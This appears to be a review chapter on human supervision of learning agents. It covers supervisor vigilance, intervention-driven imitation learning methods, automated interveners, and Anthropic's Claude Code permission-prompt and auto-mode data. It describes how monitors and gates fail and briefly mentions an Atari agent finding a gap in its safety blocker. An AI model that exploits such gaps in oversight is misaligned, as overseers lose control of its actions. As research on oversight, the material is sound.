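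After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples for the classifier would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. That is more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Each example would have taken about 22 hours of watching, compared with about two minutes with the beginner agent.

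The safer the agent, the more supervision time each useful label takes. Saunders and colleagues point out that more efficient learning algorithms can make this worse, because the agent stops making mistakes before the blocker has enough examples. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers assume is the fastest a person can judge, the 110 days only shrink to two weeks. Hazards that are hard to reach also increase supervision time. An agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it can fall off in the game Montezuma's Revenge, which the researchers estimate would take a year or more to watch.

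One proposed remedy is to make attempted catastrophes more common, for example by starting with an agent that explores aggressively or that has learned in simulation to seek them out. This works for vetoes in a slowed-down game, but few people would want to supervise such an agent in traffic.

The formula counts only attempted catastrophes as useful. Methods that copy corrections get many labels from one takeover, and methods that also learn when the supervisor doesn't intervene get a little information from every step, so both make better use of the supervisor's hours. Both still need the supervisor to be present, however. As HACO's takeover rate fell, its supervisor steered less but had to watch just as much.

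### Watching a system that is usually right

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. Supervision depends on it most when the agent is good, because errors are then rare.

A large test of this comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. Many let the user approve or veto each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by the company that develops the Claude models, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the dangerous command had no effect.

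Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue or habit may explain why the share of testers who caught the command fell from 17% to 5%, but five out of six missed it even when they had seen few prompts. Part of the drop could also have occurred because the people who clicked fastest were the ones who got through 50 prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, the 86% miss rate could be a large overestimate and the true rate would still be high.

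In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they exercise judgment when a decision is less routine.

Supervising a car is harder in one respect, because the driver gets no prompt when a decision is needed. A bored driver is also likely to look for something else to do, which delays a takeover if it requires looking away from the road. Random variation in the agent's steering, which PVP removed, adds to the strain on the driver.

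The shape-sorting study could not test vigilance because the session was too short and even the competent robot failed too often. So its finding that people missed fewer of that robot's failures only seems to be counterevidence.

### Missed interventions become approvals

Suppose the supervisor in the 100-step example is looking at a phone when the drift begins at step 40, and the car happens to return to the lane by step 60. The log then contains 100 steps without an intervention. HG-DAgger discards these steps, so it only misses a chance to learn from a correction. IWR and Sirius train the agent to repeat the drift along with the lane keeping. EIL labels the drift good enough, RLIF gives it the same reward as the rest of the drive, and MILE treats it as evidence that the supervisor would not have done much better.

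The permission experiment shows how strong this effect can be. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the testers' decisions would give a clearly dangerous command a 14% chance of rejection. Users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts, so a very low threshold, as in the Atari scheme, could still tell the two apart. If the labels came from people who had already seen 50 prompts, the dangerous command would have a 5% chance of rejection, which is hard to distinguish from 3%. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users are different people, but it shows that a tired supervisor can keep producing labels that contain almost no signal.

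RIFT still worked when a simulated supervisor missed nearly all the necessary stops, but those misses were random, so every kind of mistake led to a penalty occasionally. A tired person is probably more likely to miss mistakes that look like normal behavior than obvious ones, so some kinds might never lead to a penalty.

Checking the labels afterward can repair much of the damage, as the 20-minute correction in Road Runner did. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, reviewing all 20,000 frames would have taken about 4.4 hours, so the researchers must have skimmed them or checked only the doubtful ones. This suggests that a short review by a rested person can help more than several more hours of watching, at least when the catastrophe is easy to recognize on the screen.

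### Approvals and interruptions in practice

People change how they supervise a coding agent as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

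Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users also have fewer chances to object other than by stepping in when a turn has no approval prompts. The later post reports that 25% of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission prompts, but this figure doesn't measure how closely those users watch.

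The reasons for interrupting are at least as important to a learning algorithm as the rate. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| to supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| the user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
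| the user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| the requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the first two clearly concern the agent's behavior, and the user had presumably left out some of the missing context. An algorithm like RLIF that penalized the step before every interruption would also penalize the agent when a user decided to run the tests themselves. The "undo" command in *Learning to Drive in a Day* addressed this problem.

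Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic also says that one of its safety analyses used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. Neither statement shows that Anthropic uses approvals, rejections or interruptions as training labels. If it did, the 97% approval rate would need to be interpreted as cautiously as any other lack of intervention.

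### Letting the agent ask for help

A supervisor could do other work until the agent calls. The gate is then a learned rule, and the cost of supervision changes. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express it as

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions the supervisor performs

A switch is a change of control in either direction, and L is the time it takes, measured in actions. Each takeover has two switches, so making ten takeovers of two actions takes up 20L + 20 of the supervisor's time, while making two takeovers of ten actions takes up 4L + 20. If L is 5, because the person has to put down other work and find out what is going on, the totals are 120 and 40. Fewer, longer takeovers are better for someone who is busy elsewhere, but HACO worked better with many short ones.

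The main methods differ in what triggers a request.

| Method | The agent hands over control when | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger (2016) | a classifier predicts a large gap between its action and the expert's | fewer labels than DAgger |
| EnsembleDAgger (2018) | the actual gap or the agent's doubt is large | none in attention, since the expert acts at every step |
| LazyDAgger (2021) | SafeDAgger's classifier predicts a large gap | 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger |
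| ThriftyDAgger (2021) | the state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely | 7.9 interventions, against 10.6 when people chose the moment |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (2025) | a learned value predicts that the expert would object | 82% success, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger, for about 2,000 expert steps |

Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They argue that DAgger's constant demand for labels easily exhausts a human driver. Their classifier uses the camera image to predict whether the agent's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only those states need labels. In a racing simulator, this took far fewer labels than DAgger and produced a better driver, but the expert was a rule-based program, so the experiment did not test human fatigue.

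In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) let the agent act only if its action is close to the expert's and its ensemble of networks agrees. They wanted the agent to act as much as possible without raising the risk of failure, and they say they were not concerned with minimizing requests to the expert within a run. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the expert supplies an action at every time step, so the expert gets no rest during a run.

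SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to start and end a takeover, and it often returns control to the agent too early. LazyDAgger instead compares the supervisor's actual action with the agent's proposed action, and returns control only when the gap is well below the level that triggered the request. In three simulated walking and running tasks, this cut the number of switches by 46% to 79%. A human supervisor then helped a real robot smooth, align and fold a cloth, with ten attempts per method. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches, and SafeDAgger twice with 53. The supervisor performed more actions with LazyDAgger, 43 against 34, so LazyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time only if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action.

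*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a measure of risk. A robot can be in a familiar state and still be about to fail, such as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over. ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of success from each state, and the robot asks for help if that chance is low or the ensemble disagrees. The supervisor only sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm chooses the thresholds to match.

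Ten people tested the methods by supervising three simulated robots at once. With the three methods that request help, they played a memory card game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control (of 350) | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
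| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With several robots, ThriftyDAgger was clearly the best method, though the supervisor was still controlling a robot half the time. With a single robot, it required more work from the supervisor than HG-DAgger did, an average of 44 actions per successful run compared with 20. The resulting policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, and the extra human data probably accounts for some of that difference.

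Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use the expert's interventions to learn when the agent should ask for help. The expert first intervenes freely for two runs. The algorithm then trains a proxy value that is −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent proposals that differ too much from them, and temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier steps. These signs are the reverse of PVP's, so a high value predicts an objection. As the agent comes to match the expert, the values of its proposals fall and it asks less often. In a simplified driving scene, it asked only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole road.

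The saving depends on how one counts expert steps. For HG-DAgger and PVP, the 2,000 expert steps include every step the expert watched. For the methods that request help, they include only steps under the expert's control. This is fair if waiting for a call takes none of the expert's attention, but it also gave the new method about twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger, which reached 61%. The expert was a neural network, and Cai and colleagues did no tests with people.

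### What goes unwatched

A supervisor who watches the agent and doesn't intervene is approving its behavior, if only weakly. But when the agent chooses when to be supervised, nobody may be watching between its requests. In that case, the lack of intervention doesn't indicate approval, but EIL and MILE would treat it as if it did.

The trigger can also fail when the robot needs help. In the cloth experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight happened because the robot did not ask for help although its action was far from the right one. An ensemble has a similar weakness when all its networks make the same mistake. Saunders and colleagues require a rule for calling the supervisor to have no false negatives. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action or make sure that a person is watching. None of the methods above guarantees this. The Road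 Runner agent that found a gap in its blocker could also find a gap in a rule for requesting help.

A budget for help requests does not ensure that the agent asks whenever it is in danger. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds so that 1% of visited states exceed each one, whether the agent is nearly perfect or dangerous a tenth of the time. In the second case, most of the danger falls below the thresholds. The only way to find out which case applies is to watch some runs in which the agent did not ask for help, which uses the attention that the method was supposed to save.

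The supervisor also has to respond in time. *LazyDAgger* assumes that the task can pause during a change of control, and in the three-robot study the robots stood idle for an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger. Unlike a robot arm, a car in a bend can't wait. For tasks that allow delay, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system block any action that might lead to a new state and send it to a person to judge later. Nobody then has to be on call, and an overlooked request only delays the task.

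### Automated interveners

Another way to save attention is to let a second learned system step in. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one for robot arms that learn by reinforcement learning. They argue that most human effort in such training goes to runs that are not unsafe but make no progress. Their system estimates the value V of each state, between 0 and 1, and calculates a risk from the last few steps:

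risk = (1 − V) × Σ weight × (expected progress − actual change in V)

Older steps have smaller weights. If the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the last three steps have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, a robot stuck at V = 0.4 has a risk of 0.03, and one that fell to 0.4 by losing 0.05 per step has a risk of 0.11. This fits Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people react more to a value that falls over several steps than to a single bad action. However, because of the factor 1 − V, a robot stuck at V = 0.9 has a risk of only 0.005, so a stall just before the end hardly raises the risk.

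When the risk exceeds a threshold, the system finds the most similar past intervention in its records and takes a good state from later in that run as its goal. A recovery policy then moves the robot toward that state. This policy learned by behavioral cloning from the parts of past runs that lead from an intervention to a good state, so past takeovers provide training data for the intervener as well as the agent.

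On five real tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel, a person controlled the robot for 14.6% of the training steps with the system and 34.3% without it, and the share fell on every task. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, the increase could be due to chance.

These percentages include the time supervisors spend steering but not the time they spend watching. *UniIntervene++*, a later system that trains the intervener alongside the agent, also counts only the steps under human control. It keeps human override as an external safety layer, so someone still has to be ready to take over. Because the automated system handles the frequent, harmless stalls, the supervisor has to watch for rare, dangerous moments, which is the kind of monitoring people do worst.

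Coding agents now also have automated systems that intervene when an action is dangerous. Anthropic's auto mode replaces permission prompts with a classifier that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves.

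Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still lets 11% through. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

One compromise is to have a person check the commands the classifier allows. In the experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six, about 5%. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands a day instead of dozens of routine ones, but the experiment did not test that.
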